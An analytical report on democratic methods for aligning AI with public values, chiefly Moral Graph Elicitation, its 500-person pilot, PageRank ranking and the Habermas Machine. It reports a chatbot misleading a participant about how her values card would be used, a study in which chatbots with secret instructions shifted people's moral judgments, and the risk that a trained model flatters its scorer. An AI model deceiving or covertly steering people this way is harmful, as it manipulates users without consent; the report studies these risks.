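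In a study of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, the researchers tested how common this problem is. They wrote everyday prompts with answers that expressed contrasting values, along with a balanced answer. Their analysis used two dimensions from international research on values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

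People's choices varied widely within every country. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, the models' answers were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side, and their scores covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. The result depends partly on another language model, GPT-4o, which classified the answers and matched the researchers' labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time on a set of examples. Newer models may behave differently. Still, the gap is large, and these two dimensions cover only a small part of what people may disagree about.

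To collect rankings, developers usually ask a model the same question several times with some randomness. This rarely produced the missing views: on average, only 15 per cent of the sets of four answers contained a traditional one, and 30 per cent contained one that expressed survival values. Asking a single model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent, and did much better than random sampling from all 21 models. Training on sets written this way also made it easier for models to learn either side of each dimension.

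Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can study disagreement over the same question. People also explained their choices in 44 per cent of cases. Even the improved method often left out traditional or survival values, so some people may not find an answer they like.

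OpenAI's study partly avoided the problem, because three of its four answers to each prompt were meant to express different realistic opinions. Participants still depended on OpenAI's idea of which opinions were realistic, whereas anyone on Polis could add a missing view in their own words. That advantage can disappear during training, because the grader only compares the answers it gets. If neither answer follows a principle, comparing them cannot teach the model to follow it.

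### Use in deployed models

In these accounts, neither company reports deploying a model trained on a publicly drafted constitution. When Anthropic published its results in October 2023, Claude still relied on the constitution written by employees, and the public model was an experiment. OpenAI changed its Spec in response to public input, but the public did not draft it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of several ways to gather feedback on a document that the company continues to revise. As of October 2026, it is unconfirmed whether any developer has since deployed a model with a publicly drafted constitution.

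## The moral graph: from interviews to ranked values

Klingefjord and colleagues blame the vague principles in Anthropic's public constitution on the kind of input that Polis collects. Participants can submit any comment, so the results mix values with policies, goals and vague hopes, and two people who vote for "The AI should be fun" may not share a value. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, collects more specific input. A chatbot interviews each participant about one difficult question, a language model condenses the interview into a short card, and participants judge which cards are wiser.

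### What a values card records

The method builds on Charles Taylor's idea of values as non-instrumental criteria for choosing. In Taylor's account, people weigh how much they want each option, but they also see some options as noble and others as mundane. That is hard to record in a form a computer can use, so Klingefjord and colleagues ask the simpler question of what a person pays attention to when choosing.

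Each thing a person says they pay attention to when making a choice is an attentional policy. A policy counts towards a value only if it is constitutive, meaning the person sees paying attention to that thing as part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. A values card lists these policies under a title and a short summary.

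Different meanings of "honesty" become separate cards. One is about evidence, another is about being misunderstood, and a third is about whether the words feel true to the speaker, even as a physical sensation. People who say they value honesty can compare cards to see whether they mean the same thing.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the format also makes values harder to fake. People can pick up a slogan from a rousing speech, but only someone who regularly chooses by a value knows what to look for when applying it. This argument would be stronger if participants wrote their own lists of what to look for, but a language model writes them and participants only have to approve them.

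### From a slogan to a card

Participants first pick one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In one, a girl who describes herself as Christian is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In the others, a parent wants a ten-year-old to do his homework, and somebody asks which weapons the rioters of January 6 used. The chatbot, which runs on GPT-4, asks what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. Few people answer with attentional policies, so the chatbot has four kinds of follow-up question:

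| Kind of question | What the chatbot asks |
|---|---|
| Similar choices | What do you pay attention to when you choose by this value? |
| Underlying good | What good thing is your rule or slogan there to protect? |
| Personal history | When have you lived by this value, and what did you notice then? |
| Role models | Whom do you admire for this value, and what would that person notice? |

One woman first answered that the girl should not do it, because life is sacred to God, the baby has a soul and abortion is murder. The chatbot asked for a personal story. She replied with the commandment against killing, so it asked again, this time about a difficult decision. She then recalled thinking she was pregnant in college. She was already a Christian but would have had an abortion, because she was more concerned about herself. Looking back, she noticed how scared she had been and that she hadn't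 fully considered the outcome. She now thinks about how others would feel and turns to the Bible for guidance.

Under the resulting card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The card lists four things to attend to: situations where those beliefs guide the user's decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not following them. The list omits other people's feelings, which she had stressed, and includes loyalty and blessing, which she had not mentioned.

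She accepted the card as her own on the condition that it applied only to Christians. She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith would violate hers. The chatbot assured her that the card was personal and would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with everybody. This was misleading, because the cards are meant to shape a model that many people use. She repeated her condition and the chatbot thanked her, but the card omits it.

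The card also omits her view that abortion is wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because they want to get past ideology to the personal values underneath it. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which describes an earlier version of the method, likewise proposes interviewing people with "bad values" until they arrive at a motive that others can relate to. But the belief that a fetus has a soul is a reason for her conclusion, and a card that lists things to pay attention to has no place for it. Two people could agree on everything ChatGPT should consider and still disagree about whether abortion is permissible.

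### Merging the cards

Before a card enters the graph, software checks whether someone has already expressed the same value. It searches for existing cards with similar attentional policies, ignoring the titles, and a language model then decides whether any of them match the new card. Two cards match if following either would direct a person's attention to exactly the same things, and if the person who wrote each card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.

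If a card matches, the participant sees the existing card instead of a new one and is asked how well it fits. If none matches, the new card joins the collection. The card the woman saw could have come from an earlier interview, which might explain the unexpected loyalty and blessing.

The graph itself has five parts, which Klingefjord and colleagues write as $G=(S,C,U,V,E)$:

- **Scenarios ($S$):** situations in which it is unclear how a language model should behave, such as the girl's question.
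- **Contexts ($C$):** short descriptions of what matters morally in a scenario, such as "When advising someone in distress". A language model writes these.
- **Users ($U$):** the participants.
- **Values ($V$):** the cards that remain after merging.
- **Edges ($E$):** arrows from one value to another that participants judged wiser in a particular context.

The organisers choose the scenarios and the participants, and the process produces the rest.

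### What counts as wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" narrowly. Value A is wiser than value B for a given person and context if the person no longer needs B once she has learned to choose by A. This can happen because A clarifies what was important about B all along, which Taylor calls an epistemic gain, or because A balances B with something else that matters.

The idea of balancing comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose a hiring committee compares two philosophers, one more original and the other clearer. In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) argues that the committee can weigh these qualities because both are parts of a more comprehensive value, philosophical talent, which determines how much each counts. She thinks the same is true of considerations that seem to have little in common, such as the cost, taste and healthfulness of a meal, although the comprehensive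 value often has no name.

Philosophers dispute this. Okapal's *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* challenges Chang's case that a choice needs such a value. Chang herself accepts that some considerations cannot be combined, and claims only that her view deserves to be taken seriously. Even if she is right, the moral graph also needs someone to put the balancing value on a card and most of the others to recognise it as an improvement.

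To find out whether they do, GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. In an example based on the parent's question, the model starts with two cards, "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", and identifies their shared aim, a sense of achievement and personal growth. It then works out that the person has learned that curiosity can drive growth better than discipline alone, and how each attentional policy changes as a result. In the finished story, somebody forces themselves to stick to routines until they are exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy leads to hours of happy research, and they learn that curiosity works better.

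Each participant reads three such stories, chosen for their similarity to the participant's own value, and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked if the person became wiser. If a majority agree, the graph gets an arrow from discipline to curiosity in the context "When motivation is an issue". Some pairs get no arrow. Someone who moves from curiosity to a healthy family environment, for instance, has started to care about something else and doesn't understand the old value any better.

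The model writes each story to make the change look like progress, which is an obvious weakness. It could just as easily write one about somebody who chased every new interest and finished nothing until they learned through regular practice to value discipline. If participants approved of that story too, their answers would show that GPT-4 can write a persuasive story, not that curiosity is wiser. Showing the reversed story to half of the participants would test this, but the published procedure does not include that step. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and suggest using real experiences from participants' interviews instead.

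### Finding the winning value

Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, to pick the winning values in each context. A page scores highly if other high-scoring pages link to it, and here the links are arrows between values.

Suppose a context has four value cards, A, B, C and D. Participants judged A wiser than both B and C, and D wiser than A, so arrows run from B and C to A, and from A to D. Somebody wandering through the cards follows an arrow at each step with probability 0.85 (the usual damping factor) and otherwise jumps to a card at random. No arrow leaves D, so from there she always jumps. A card's score is the share of time she spends on it in the long run.

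Random jumps give every card the same basic score, $b$. B and C get nothing else, A also gets 85 per cent of the scores of B and C, and D gets 85 per cent of A's:

$$B=C=b,\qquad A=b+0.85\,(B+C)=2.7b,\qquad D=b+0.85A=3.295b$$

The four scores must add up to 1, so $b$ is about 0.125.

| Value | Arrows pointing to it | Score | Score without the arrow from A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.338 | 0.474 |
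| B | 0 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| C | 0 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| D | 1 | **0.412** | 0.175 |

D wins although A has more direct support, because judgements in the graph build on one another. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to recruiting for an unusual job by asking everybody for the best person they know, then asking those people the same question. A simple vote would miss an excellent candidate whom only a few people know.

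The drawback is that a single arrow can decide the result. Suppose 20 people judged the story that leads from A to D, and 11 of them said yes. If one of the 11 changes her answer, the majority disappears, and D drops from first place to joint last. Even nearly unanimous support for the arrows from B and C to A would make no difference if every arrow counts equally. Klingefjord and colleagues do not say whether an arrow with more votes carries more weight.

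The damping factor also affects the ranking. A and D tie at 0.5, and A wins at any lower setting. The Meaning Alignment Institute proposed a similar setting in its earlier version, to control how far software follows a chain of judgements beyond what people directly endorsed. The institute described this as a possible trade-off between wisdom and democratic legitimacy, so choosing the number is partly a political decision.

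Following the chain is easiest to justify when the people along it know the subject. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's example, Alice considers Betty's value wiser than her own, and Betty considers Carla's wiser than hers. Software might count Alice as supporting Carla's value too, because she evidently trusts Betty on this subject, although endorsing Betty's value is not quite the same as endorsing her judgement of other values. The case for following the chain is even weaker in the later version of the method, where the people who judge the move from A to D need not have lived by either value.

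### Do majority votes disappear?

Klingefjord and colleagues reject voting on values, averaging them, and searching for statements that bridge groups because, they argue, all three methods select "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They liken the moral graph to Wikipedia, where many people work on one shared structure and eventually approve of it. They also suggest that information about contexts and how values fit together could help overcome the impasses of social choice theory, but they do not try to prove this.

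The extra information helps with some disagreements. People who seem to disagree may have different situations in mind, and a graph, unlike a vote on general principles, can record that one value is wiser for somebody in distress and another for somebody who wants facts. But a majority vote decides each arrow, so the old problems with voting can return.

One of these is Condorcet's cycle. If three participants ranked discipline, curiosity and family life in the same pattern as the residents who disagreed about the empty plot, the majority arrows would form a circle and no value would be the wisest. Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles when a question is really about who wins and who loses. Their method can't resolve these cases, so they suggest separate models for different people or another procedure, such as voting. They found only one small cycle in their trial, and ignored its arrows.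 That is encouraging, but GPT-4 only wrote stories about pairs in which one value looked like a plausible improvement on the other. The 85 cards made 3,570 possible pairs, but there were only 100 arrows, which means that many potential cycles could not have appeared.

PageRank also breaks Arrow's requirement that the order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Suppose seven cards point to A instead of two, and nothing else changes. A now beats D by 0.333 to 0.331, although a majority still judges D wiser than A. How cards are merged can also change the winner. If the software fails to merge two cards that both express D, and A points to both, each receives half of what A passes on. In the four-value example, each copy would score 0.239 and A would win with 0.300.

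Minorities have less protection in a moral graph than under a bridging score, which requires support from every group the software finds. An arrow requires only a majority of the people who judged the story, and that majority might come entirely from the larger group. The graph can compensate for this if it includes a context that fits the minority's situation.

The "Religious Adherence" card ended up in a part of the graph about religion, so it did not have to compete with every secular value. The winner there was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which has ChatGPT attend to the user's personal relationship with her faith and to her own conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues welcome this result as less ideological. But it is also very different from the original answer, "don't do it", and they do not report whether the woman who gave that answer agreed with the change.

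### How a model would learn from the graph

Klingefjord and colleagues leave training for later work but describe two ways to do it. One resembles Constitutional AI:

1. A language model identifies the moral context of the conversation.
2. Software looks up the highest-scoring value for that context.
3. People or a language model rate several possible replies by how well they follow that value's attentional policies.
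4. The main model trains on these ratings.

The steps repeat for every reply because the context can change. For example, a user who asks for advice may start to panic, and a different value then applies. Repeating the steps also limits each value's influence to the situations it was chosen for.

The other way uses the order of the values directly. For the homework question, a language model would write one reply based on discipline and another based on curiosity. The main model would then learn to prefer the reply based on curiosity, the value that participants judged wiser.

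One of the researchers tested the lookup, without training a model, in a conversation about a child who does not want to take his Ritalin. At each turn, GPT-4 identified the context, retrieved a matching card and used the card's policies to write a reply. Software can therefore use the cards on a question nobody was interviewed about, but one conversation by a member of the team is not enough to establish how reliably it does so, or whether a trained model would behave the same way.

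Which card the language model retrieves depends on how it describes the context. If it classifies the girl's question as a case of distress, it may retrieve quite a different card than if it classifies the question as a matter of faith. Participants' votes decide which card wins within a context, but not which context applies. Klingefjord and colleagues also mention that participants describe the values they themselves would use to answer, but a good AI system may need different ones. In therapy, for instance, its role may differ from a human therapist's.

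### The wider case for "thick" models of value

The moral graph team has since joined other researchers to argue for aligning both AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *Full-Stack Alignment*). In their example, a person wants meaningful connection, but a social media platform measures this as daily active users and the market measures it as quarterly revenue, so less of the original value remains at each level.

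They criticise two common ways of representing values. One is to record only preferences, as kidney exchanges do. Preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, so a person who puts her career first looks the same whether she is ambitious or gives in to others' expectations. Preferences also leave out reasons. If one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the difference looks like a matter of taste, although each side has arguments that the other could answer. Researchers can exclude choices made under addiction, but deciding which choices to exclude requires some idea of what is good for people.

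The other way is to write values down as ordinary text, as in Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec. Suppose a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, and the system's only instruction is to be helpful. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts. That instruction doesn't specify which of these is most helpful, and the effect of adding another principle is hard to predict. Open-ended text also allows slogans that signal a person's political side.

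Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models instead, which build in an account of what values are and how they relate to each other. They describe four ways to do this:

- Restrict what a value can be about or what form it takes.
- Require a connection to real situations or practices, for instance that a community actually accepts a norm.
- Test whether a value has some basic fitness, such as remaining useful from many people's points of view.
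- Accept a value only if it is a demonstrable improvement on another.

The moral graph's cards restrict the form a value can take, and its arrows record improvements. Edelman and colleagues use the graph as their case study. They also imagine AI representatives that use such graphs to negotiate for citizens when decisions must be made too quickly for a vote.

They compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits how people can express themselves but not what they can say. The interview about abortion casts doubt on this comparison. The card's form had room for the woman's attention to her faith, but not for her conclusion or her condition that it apply only to Christians. A rule about form can therefore favour some moral views over others. This one favours people who think the girl should follow her own conscience over people who think the answer is the same for everyone.

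A values card is also text. "Signs of genuine curiosity in the user" is more specific than "be helpful", but a language model has to interpret both. Edelman and colleagues warn that after long conversations with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. Their warning is about values written as plain text, but it applies equally to a card that a chatbot drafts and a participant approves.

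They concede that thick models are "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. As of October 2026, the paper seems to have received no direct published reply. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) supports part of the paper's diagnosis. It questions whether preferences represent values adequately, whether being rational means satisfying as many preferences as possible, and whether training on preferences is a sound way to make AI safe. It also objects that current training methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. These objections give developers a reason to look beyond preferences, but whether a moral graph does better depends on how it performs with real participants.

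## The moral graph pilot with 500 Americans

In 2023, Klingefjord and colleagues tested Moral Graph Elicitation on 500 Americans, with funding from OpenAI. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant talked to the chatbot about one of the three contentious questions (abortion, homework or the January 6 rioters' weapons), judged three stories and answered a survey. The median participant took 15 minutes. The pilot produced a graph of 85 values cards and 100 arrows.

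| What participants did or said | Share |
|---|---|
| Finished the interview with a values card | 97% |
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Felt that their card represented them well after merging | 95% |
| Thought their card had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for the other participants | 75.2% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

### Do people recognise their cards?

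The 97 per cent figure shows that the chatbot can produce a card for almost anybody, including people who start with a slogan, but not that the cards are accurate. The figure presumably includes the woman whose card left out her condition that it apply only to Christians.

Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, which is a good result for recognition, the easiest of the five tests of faithfulness. They had just helped to draft their cards and could edit them until they were satisfied, so they had little reason to reject them. A harder test would be to show each person their own card next to a stranger's card on the same question and ask which is theirs.

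Such a test would be useful because many participants got a card from somebody else's interview. With 85 cards for 500 people, nearly six people share each card on average. The 95 per cent who were happy with their merged card may have been happy because the software merges accurately, or because the cards are general enough for people to accept one that isn't quite theirs.

Nobody took the interview twice, so the trial doesn't show whether a participant's answers would be stable. It also didn't test whether the cards predict participants' preferences. Researchers could have used each participant's card to write a reply to a new question, then checked whether the participant preferred it to a reply based on another card. The Meaning Alignment Institute's first account of the trial, *OpenAI x DFT* (October 2023), mentions a plan to write replies from the cards and ask whether they express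 the values as people had meant them. The institute does not seem to have published results. It also warned that participants were judging only the process, and that satisfaction would probably fall once a graph had real consequences that some people disliked.

Klingefjord and colleagues describe the figure for fair placement in three ways. In the main text, participants saw their own card with two neighbours from the finished graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that their card's position was fair. In the abstract, 89 per cent thought the whole graph was fair, although nobody in this step had to look at more than three of its 85 cards. In an appendix, what appears to be the same figure is given as the share of people with a "less wise" card who endorsed the winning card over their own. That would be a much stronger finding,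 since people can accept a result as fair and still prefer their own value. The question in the main text supports only the first description.

The researchers also wanted the graph to withstand political campaigns. They had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was, and found no correlation between this rating and how well people felt that their values expressed what they cared about. So participants who began with slogans did not feel that the chatbot had tried to convert them. But nearly everyone was satisfied, so a correlation would be hard to detect, and satisfaction does not measure resistance to manipulation. Researchers could test that resistance by showing half of the participants a campaign message before the interview and seeing whether their cards differ from the others'.

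### Cards from one question, used for another

The researchers tested whether values gathered for one question apply to other questions, because a graph built from three questions would otherwise be of little use. They showed participants a mix of cards from their own question and the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply to their own. Participants chose cards from their own question 38.2 per cent of the time and cards from the other questions 38.3 per cent of the time.

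Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise, but the way they picked the cards weakens that evidence. For each participant, software took the 12 cards that people had selected most often so far and the 12 newest, then showed the six most similar to the participant's own card. Someone who had picked the abortion question would therefore rarely have seen a card about the rioters' weapons that had no bearing on abortion. The two percentages compare only cards that the software had already selected for similarity.

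Cards could also do equally well on every question because they are vague, the fault Klingefjord and colleagues find in Anthropic's public constitution. The result is hard to reconcile with their view that values depend heavily on context. If a card's source question makes no difference, separating the graph by context may matter less than they think. A better test would draw cards at random from the first three questions, use them to write replies to a fourth, and ask people to judge those replies.

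### How coherent is the graph?

The researchers call the graph coherent because they found only one small cycle among its arrows. This is weak evidence, because the arrows connect at most 2.8 per cent of the possible pairs of cards.

A comparison with chance shows how little one cycle means in such a sparse graph. If 100 arrows were placed at random among the 3,570 pairs, each pointing in a random direction, an average of about 2.1 of the 98,770 possible groups of three cards would have arrows between all three pairs. A quarter of those triangles would run in a circle, which makes about 0.5 cycles of three arrows. A similar calculation gives about 0.4 cycles of four arrows. A random graph would therefore have about one small cycle, plus some longer ones. The real arrows probably cluster among related cards, which would make cycles more likely, so the low count is some evidence that Americans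 agree on an order of values, but it can't establish that they do.

Some of the coherence also comes from the rules for drawing arrows. According to its 2023 account, the Meaning Alignment Institute drops an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, or if the answers are too widely spread. It also leaves out arrows that would create loops. Disagreement about direction eliminated only two of the 71 candidate arrows with enough votes. That is more encouraging than the absence of loops, since it means participants rarely wanted to reverse a story. In the later paper, the researchers report 100 arrows and say they omitted a conflict about 4 per cent of the time, but they do not explain why the numbers changed.

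Each arrow is also based on few judgements. Five hundred people judging three stories each produce at most 1,500 judgements, or an average of 15 per arrow if none went to stories that failed. If 10 out of 15 people approve of a story, the true approval rate could plausibly be between about 42 and 85 per cent. Some arrows may exist by chance, and a single arrow can determine which value wins in a context.

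The institute claims that Republicans and Democrats who favoured different values often agreed that a third value was wiser than either. To confirm this, the team searched the data for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat voted for different values but both judged the same third value wiser. By that description, one Republican and one Democrat are enough to make a case, so the search shows that such agreement happens, but not that most members of either party share it. A stronger test would count each party's votes on each arrow separately and report how many arrows have a majority in both parties.

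### One "expert" value

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a moral graph gets wiser as more people take part, because PageRank can rank a value highly even if just a few experienced people hold it. They report in their abstract that "expert" values, such as those of women who had sought advice about abortion, often rise to the top even though nobody defines in advance who the experts are.

The evidence covers one value, "Informed Autonomy". After the trial, the researchers used a prompt and found 60 conversations in which the participant had mentioned having or considering an abortion. These conversations had produced 20 different values. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common, appearing in 22 per cent of the conversations, or about 13. As the researchers added arrows from more participants, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

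This is a useful example of how PageRank and voting can differ. But the other 19 values came from people with the same kind of experience, and the paper does not report how they ranked. If half of them ranked low, the process would be favouring one expert opinion over others rather than expertise in general. The woman behind the "Religious Adherence" card probably meets the researchers' definition of an expert too, yet her card lost to another.

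The claim would be more convincing if the researchers had defined "expert" before the trial, followed all 20 values, and repeated the calculation with the participants in different orders. It would also help to know how many people without this experience held "Informed Autonomy", because a value popular with everybody could rise for reasons unrelated to experts.

### The comparison with Polis

Klingefjord and colleagues ran two consultations on Polis, each with 300 participants from an equivalent sample, to compare their method with the one behind Anthropic's public constitution. One repeated Anthropic's invitation to help pick rules for a chatbot. The other asked what ChatGPT should consider when it answers the girl who is thinking about an abortion. The moral graph process scored higher on every survey question the researchers considered relevant, including whether people trusted the process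 and whether their submissions captured what they cared about.

The second consultation is the fairer comparison, because the first differs in its question as well as its method. But the second still put Polis at a disadvantage, because its starting statements were the first 25 chat responses from the moral graph trial. Polis participants were therefore voting on the kind of raw answers that the interview is designed to get past.

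It is also unclear why people gave the higher scores. They may well prefer a personal interview to voting on a list of statements, whatever happens to the cards afterwards. To find out whether the graph adds anything, researchers could give everyone the same interview, then have half judge stories and half vote on the cards. In the actual comparison, neither group saw a model trained on its answers, so the survey can't show which method produces better guidance for a model.

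### Could the interviewer change the answers?

In the 2023 survey, 71 per cent of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. This benefits them, but it complicates the claim that the process recorded their values. Talking to a chatbot may have helped them put existing convictions into words, or they may have picked up new ones from its questions.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how far a chatbot can shift people's moral judgments when instructed to. They had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral eight situations were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the situation again. For four of the situations, the chatbot discussed the situation and had secret instructions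 to shift the rating: down if it was above 5, up if it was below, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. For the other four, a chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven people rated the situations once more about two weeks later.

| Average rating | Before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
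| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient one (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, but the evidence is indirect, since a person can notice such an attempt and still like the chatbot.

The immediate effect is better established than the lasting one. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer again. To check for this, the researchers looked separately at high and low first ratings among people who had unrelated chats. Neither set of ratings moved during the five minutes, but the high ratings fell over the following two weeks, so part of the lasting shift towards leniency might have happened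 without persuasion. The chatbot also had little consistent influence on how severely people wanted to punish the same behaviour.

The experiment shows a risk for the moral graph. The persuading chatbot politely asked people for their reasons, restated them and offered a few further considerations, always ending on a question. The graph's interviewer works in much the same style, and participants would have trouble telling from the conversation whether it was biased. A developer who wanted certain values to win could bias the interviewer toward them, and participants might still approve their cards.

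Teng and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that a neutral interview has the same effect. Their chatbot was instructed to move each rating in a particular direction, whereas the moral graph's interviewer was instructed to find out what people pay attention to. The comparison chatbot did not discuss morality at all, so the experiment can't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of thinking about a situation for five minutes. A neutral conversation might also lead people to moderate an extreme first rating. To settle this, the experiment would need a third group who discuss the same situations with a chatbot that doesn't try to move their ratings.

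An interviewer's bias can also be unintentional. If one language model's questions tend to focus on autonomy and another's on duty, the same person could end up with different cards. Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4. Researchers could test for this bias by randomly assigning participants to different models and comparing the cards.

GPT-4's stories are a more obvious way the model could influence people, as Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. The Hong Kong experiment tested conversations rather than stories, but it makes it more urgent to find out how much the stories sway people.

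### What followed the trial

In October 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted to build a graph from 100 questions instead of three, with participants from around the world. It estimated that recruiting them and running the software would cost $50,000. It would then train a version of ChatGPT on the graph and test whether people preferred it. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper that they were already training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users liked it. They also acknowledged that a sample of Americans could not show how the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China.

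In *Wise AI*, a grant application on the funding site Manifund, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset, an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper within four to six months. He wrote that the project could fail if a graph had to be much bigger than expected to improve on existing methods. His final report has no results and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* describes a model that appeared in 2024, a version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 trained to answer harmful, emotionally heavy or exploratory questions. For each training question, a language model identified what someone in that situation should pay attention to and wrote a reply based on those considerations. The trained model marks which parts of its answer draw on which consideration, so a reader can check them.

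WiseLLama uses the format of the values cards, but its training conversations are synthetic. Its description does not mention the 500 Americans or their graph, reports no evaluation, and warns that the model's grasp of values may not match real-world ethics. WiseLLama shows that developers can train a model to refer to values in this format, but it is not evidence that the participants' values carry through to a model's behaviour.

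| Announced | What seems to have come of it by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Graph from 100 questions with participants worldwide | No published graph |
| Larger graph for training a model | On the institute's project list as a "synthetic" graph in progress; no published graph |
| Version of ChatGPT trained on the graph | No published model; WiseLLama used synthetic conversations |
| Test of whether people prefer the trained model | No published results |
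| Academic paper on the trained model | None; WiseLLama has no accompanying paper |
| Graph for the debate over housing in San Francisco | A written proposal without funding |

The Meaning Alignment Institute does not explain "synthetic" in the list, but the word seems to mean that a language model, rather than a larger public, would supply the values. A graph built that way could be useful for training, but it would no longer model what any particular citizens value.

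Independent replications would help most, since the team that invented the method also ran the trial, wrote the survey and chose the comparison. None seems to have appeared. The Meaning Alignment Institute has meanwhile written more about markets, institutions and the character of AI models, and it has not announced a larger graph in any post listed in its newsletter up to February 2026. That month, Klingefjord's *Model Integrity and Character* praised Anthropic's new 84-page constitution for Claude, which the company wrote itself, as a better approach than OpenAI's long list of rules.

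Reactions on forums have been mostly friendly and short. *Model Integrity*, a post on the institute's later work, praises the moral graph because it resembles the way cultures evolve. *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al* also praises the method and says it could help groups of people reach agreement, but expresses doubt that it will do much to align AI.

Klingefjord and colleagues expect a model trained on values cards to be less prone to over-optimisation, which means pursuing a measure so hard that it no longer serves its purpose. They argue that each card applies only in its own context and is closer than a preference to what people care about. But training still needs somebody to score how well a reply follows a card. A model trained hard enough on those scores could learn to sound curious about a child's interests, or to flatter the scorer, without giving a parent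 better advice. The team's demonstration about a child who does not want to take his Ritalin avoided this problem because GPT-4 only read the cards and was never trained to score well on them.

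## Group statements chosen by predicted agreement

Two other systems use what each participant has written to predict which statements that participant would endorse, then use the predictions to choose text for the whole group. They do this without first producing a values card, which describes what a person cares about. The food charity's models similarly predicted votes, but they chose between existing organisations, whereas in these two systems a language model also writes the options.

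The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, looks for one statement that a small group can accept. Generative social choice, developed mainly at Harvard, produces a short slate of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Participants never talk to one another. Instead, like a caucus mediator, the system collects each person's views in private and then proposes a statement that all of them might accept.

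Groups of about five UK residents discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements based on the opinions.
3. A second, smaller model, the personal reward model, predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners.
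5. Participants rate and rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of it. The software then runs steps 2 to 4 again, with the critiques as extra input.
7. Participants rank the revised statements and choose between the best of them and the best initial one.

A single reward model predicts every participant's ranking, and its only personal input is the participant's written opinion. The researchers trained it on earlier participants' rankings, which they split into pairwise comparisons and fitted with a Bradley–Terry model. It can therefore make predictions about someone who has never compared anything, whereas the food charity's volunteers had to answer dozens of questions before their choices could be predicted.

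The voting rule is the Schulze method, which can pick a winner even when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose nine people rank three drafts. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them C, A, B, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, and a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5. The method therefore ranks A above C, in effect ignoring the narrowest victory in the cycle, and A wins.

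It also satisfies independence of clones, which means that near-identical drafts do not split the vote. This is useful because a language model that writes 16 drafts from the same five opinions will probably repeat itself. In the moral graph, by contrast, an unmerged duplicate could make a value lose first place.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a review by many of the same researchers, reports that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win people's endorsement. The reward model was small and already dated in 2024, but it outperformed a large general-purpose model because its training data came from the same task.

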